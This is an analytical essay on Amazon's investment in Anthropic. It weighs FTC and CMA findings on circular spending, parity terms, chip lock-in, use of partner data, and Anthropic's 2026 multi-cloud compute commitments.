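"Entry" overstates what Amazon did, though, because it helped an existing competitor grow. Anthropic was already two years old when Amazon invested, and Google had put $550 million into it earlier in 2023. How much credit Amazon deserves depends on who would have funded Anthropic otherwise. If Google would have, Anthropic would have relied heavily on a company whose Gemini models compete directly with Claude, and a second large backer probably made it more independent. If other investors would have provided the money, Amazon added less.

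An investment like this can also remove a competitor, if the investor stops developing its own models. Executives at one unnamed cloud provider agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they already had a stake in a developer. Even if that provider was Amazon, it did not stop developing its own models. In December 2024, weeks after investing another $4 billion in Anthropic, it launched Nova, a new family of models. However, Amazon used Claude for its new Alexa voice assistant, according to press reports that FTC staff cited, so Anthropic seems to have replaced some of Amazon's own work.

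### Non-exclusive terms, and what they leave open

Under the non-exclusive terms that the CMA described, Anthropic sold Claude directly and through Google's Vertex AI, a service much like Bedrock. According to press reports, it had also promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Microsoft's terms with OpenAI were much more restrictive. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019 and had built a supercomputer solely for OpenAI's use.

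Amazon's claim therefore described the contracts accurately. It is harder to say how much Anthropic relied on AWS in practice, because the CMA redacted the share of Anthropic's 2023 computing that came from AWS.

A contract can also be non-exclusive and still restrict how a developer competes. FTC staff found that at least one of the three partnerships had a parity term, which effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly. The developer could not release a new model on its own service first, or attract customers there with a substantially better version. One cloud provider wrote that its main request was to get models and updates at the same time as others. It had also sought equal features, pricing, marketing and sales commissions.

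Such a term protects the cloud provider's customers from getting second-best models, but it also weakens the developer's bargaining power. If Anthropic had promised simultaneous release on Bedrock, for example, it could not accept a large sum from Google to launch a model on Vertex AI three months early.

FTC staff did not say which partnership contained the parity term. The CMA's decision redacts the text after its description of Anthropic's commitment to Bedrock. That text could be a parity term or something else, such as a fee. Nothing public shows that Amazon had a parity term in 2024.

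### From the investment back to AWS

According to press reports that FTC staff cited, Anthropic's September 2023 contract required it to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. Amazon's first two payments to Anthropic also came to $4 billion. Amazon would thus get the whole sum it had lent back as AWS revenue, and still hold notes that could convert into shares. FTC staff called this "circular spending".

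Anthropic's payments to AWS are not pure profit for Amazon, because AWS has to buy chips and electricity. If AWS spent 65 cents (an invented figure) to supply each dollar's worth of computing, supplying $4 billion of computing would cost it $2.6 billion. After Anthropic paid for that computing, Amazon's net spending on its stake would be $2.6 billion instead of $4 billion. Amazon saves money this way only if Anthropic would otherwise have bought the computing elsewhere.

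The risk is also lower than the headline figure suggests. One unnamed cloud provider wrote that it could resell the infrastructure it had built, or use it internally, if its partner ran out of money.

FTC staff worried about deals that combine investment with a commitment to spend on cloud computing. A developer that needs capital may accept a longer commitment than it would if it were only buying computing, and other cloud providers then lose the chance to compete for that business. Such deals are not harmful in themselves, since suppliers in many industries lend to their customers.

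One cloud provider, which staff did not name, responded to this by saying publicly that the team that decided to invest was separate from the team that negotiated spending commitments. That is not very convincing, because separate teams can still work out parts of the same bargain. Judging by the companies' documents, several of them saw investment and spending as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership.

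Those documents are anonymous, but staff also pointed to a press release in which Amazon presented the investment, the cloud commitment, the chip work and the Bedrock arrangement as parts of one collaboration. The current contracts link them more directly, because Anthropic must meet milestones to receive more of Amazon's money. Zinner reported that these milestones concern computing capacity under the companies' commercial agreements and release up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments. Anthropic had probably drawn the first $5 billion of the $20 billion originally offered. Amazon can also recover $6.2 billion of older loans by deducting it from what it owes Anthropic under some of those agreements.

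### The cost of leaving

A developer may still find it expensive to leave AWS after its spending commitment ends if it relies on Amazon's own technology. Amazon's Trainium chips are available only through AWS, and Neuron, the software for running models on them, works only with Amazon's AI chips. To leave AWS, a developer using Trainium therefore has to switch chips as well as cloud providers, and rewrite the code that deals directly with the chips.

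Moving to another cloud provider can take a long time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and its public code suggests it was still moving them 17 months later. Cloud providers may also charge customers for taking their data elsewhere.

Anthropic's ties to Trainium strengthened in November 2024, when it named AWS its primary *training* partner and said it would use Amazon's chips to train and deploy future models. Its work with Amazon on later generations of Trainium should produce chips that suit Claude better. That benefits Anthropic but also gives it more to lose by leaving. This work could also help competition in chips, where both companies have reason to want an alternative to Nvidia. FTC staff quoted a press report warning that the move could lock Anthropic in and make it harder to use other clouds or lease its own data centers.

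Two years later, Anthropic is doing both. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, using software it built for the purpose. It has also begun leasing capacity in data centers that outside partners will run for it.

The warning was too pessimistic about Anthropic, though Anthropic told investors that the software took "years of significant investment to build". A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford that, but a smaller developer that accepted the same terms from Amazon might never be able to leave.

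### Computing for other developers

Amazon also rents computing to Anthropic's competitors, and a stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to serve them less well. But withholding computing is usually a poor strategy. In a hypothetical case where AWS would earn $30 million in profit from a contract with a rival developer and Amazon owned 15% of Anthropic, turning the rival away would be profitable only if it raised Anthropic's value by more than $200 million. When chips are scarce, however, AWS loses almost nothing by turning a rival away, because it can sell the same capacity to someone else.

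Chips were scarce when Amazon invested. In 2023 some developers waited months to rent them, and one unnamed cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups. In October 2024 Amazon told investors that demand for AI capacity exceeded supply at nearly every company. FTC staff found that some partners received much larger discounts than cloud providers advertised, though staff did not know what other large customers had negotiated privately.

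This is evidence of a shortage and of large customers being served first, but it does not show that any cloud provider turned away a developer to protect its partner. The best-known later evidence about Amazon suggests that it will supply its partner's rivals. In November 2025, AWS agreed to sell OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest rival, $38 billion of computing over seven years. A start-up that cannot sign a contract of that size may not get the same access.

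The partnerships could also hurt other cloud providers. If a few developers account for much of the demand for AI computing and have promised to buy it from their investors, smaller providers will struggle to find customers large enough to justify expanding.

### What a supplier learns about its rival

Amazon sells its own models on Bedrock alongside Claude. As the operator, it can see which models customers use and how much. FTC staff found that at least one cloud provider compared usage of its own models with usage of other companies' models and based business decisions on the results. A provider could use such figures to learn which kinds of model sell best and then build its own versions.

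Some of the anonymous documents describe more direct uses. At least one cloud provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. A company in the study wrote about the risk that cloud providers would clone their partners' research. Another provider valued its partner as a guide to what computing AI developers would need in several years.

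Any of these providers could be Amazon, which had weaker models than Anthropic and so had more to learn from it than Google did. But this is an inference from Amazon's market position, and Microsoft was also building its own models.

Anthropic has since given investors a similar warning. In its stock market filing, Forlini reported, it said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's, and that what they learned about its business "could inform their competitive strategies". The warning shows that the FTC's staff were not alone in their concern, though it does not show that Amazon has misused anything.

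### Speculation or grounds for an investigation

Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who objected to the report's chapter on possible harms, advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". That chapter contains the concerns about switching costs, scarce computing power and the use of a partner's information. The case against Amazon also includes the findings on circular spending and parity terms, which come from the earlier, factual chapter that neither he nor Holyoak disputed.

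Neither commissioner defended the partnerships. Ferguson wrote that the FTC must make sure large technology companies do not control AI innovators to "blunt any potential competitive threats". Holyoak thought the study left no doubt that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested that future work might examine whether such agreements restrict free speech.

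The civil society groups that wrote to the CMA in 2024 saw the same uncertainty as a reason to investigate. Their submission could not show that Amazon had harmed competition, but the contracts were secret and only an authority could obtain them.

Ferguson's criticism is consistent with this, because a study too narrow to support conclusions about harm is also too narrow to rule harm out. FTC staff wrote that partnerships can be preferable to mergers, but that some agreements may be anti-competitive.

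Ferguson became chairman of the FTC three days after the report came out. The agency does not appear to have since brought a case against Amazon over Anthropic.

### Anthropic's cloud contracts in 2026

Anthropic now has far larger commitments to Amazon and to Amazon's competitors. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took the minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft from an amended filing of November 2, 2026. The terms for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, and most of the cancellation details come from Zinner.

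| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
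| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

These contracts are good evidence for Amazon's claim that Anthropic can work with others. Google's minimum is larger than Amazon's and is due sooner. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, by Sean's count, and Amazon's share of that is about 12%. inter.capital, an investment firm, thought that using several suppliers gave Anthropic real flexibility, but noted that Anthropic now has to keep its revenue growing ahead of a largely fixed bill.

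The Amazon contract is still a heavy obligation, and it runs the longest. It averages $11 billion a year, almost 14 times the reported average under the 2023 commitment. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it has to pay Amazon the difference.

This can make it hard for another cloud provider to win work from AWS even at a lower price. Suppose that $11 billion falls due in a given year and a competitor offers to do $2 billion of the work for $1.5 billion. If Anthropic accepts, it spends $9 billion at AWS, pays Amazon another $2 billion for computing it does not use, and pays the competitor $1.5 billion. Its bill rises from $11 billion to $12.5 billion, so it turns down the cheaper offer.

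The minimum probably does not restrict Anthropic much for now. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so $11 billion a year is a little over a quarter of its current spending. As long as it needs more than the minimum from AWS, it can give any additional work to the cheapest supplier. The minimum could become a problem in a downturn, because many of Anthropic's business customers can cut back or leave at short notice, but Anthropic cannot do the same with Amazon. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay according to use.

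Circular spending has become less of a concern as Anthropic has grown. In 2023 Amazon's money could have paid for the entire reported commitment to AWS. The $110 billion is more than three times the $33 billion that Amazon will have invested if it pays all the remaining installments, so most of it must come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

Amazon also depends more on Anthropic than it used to. By Sean's calculation, the contract makes up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion that AWS customers have committed to spend. This dependence gives Anthropic some bargaining power over Amazon, but it also gives Amazon another reason to prioritize Anthropic over smaller developers when computing capacity runs short.
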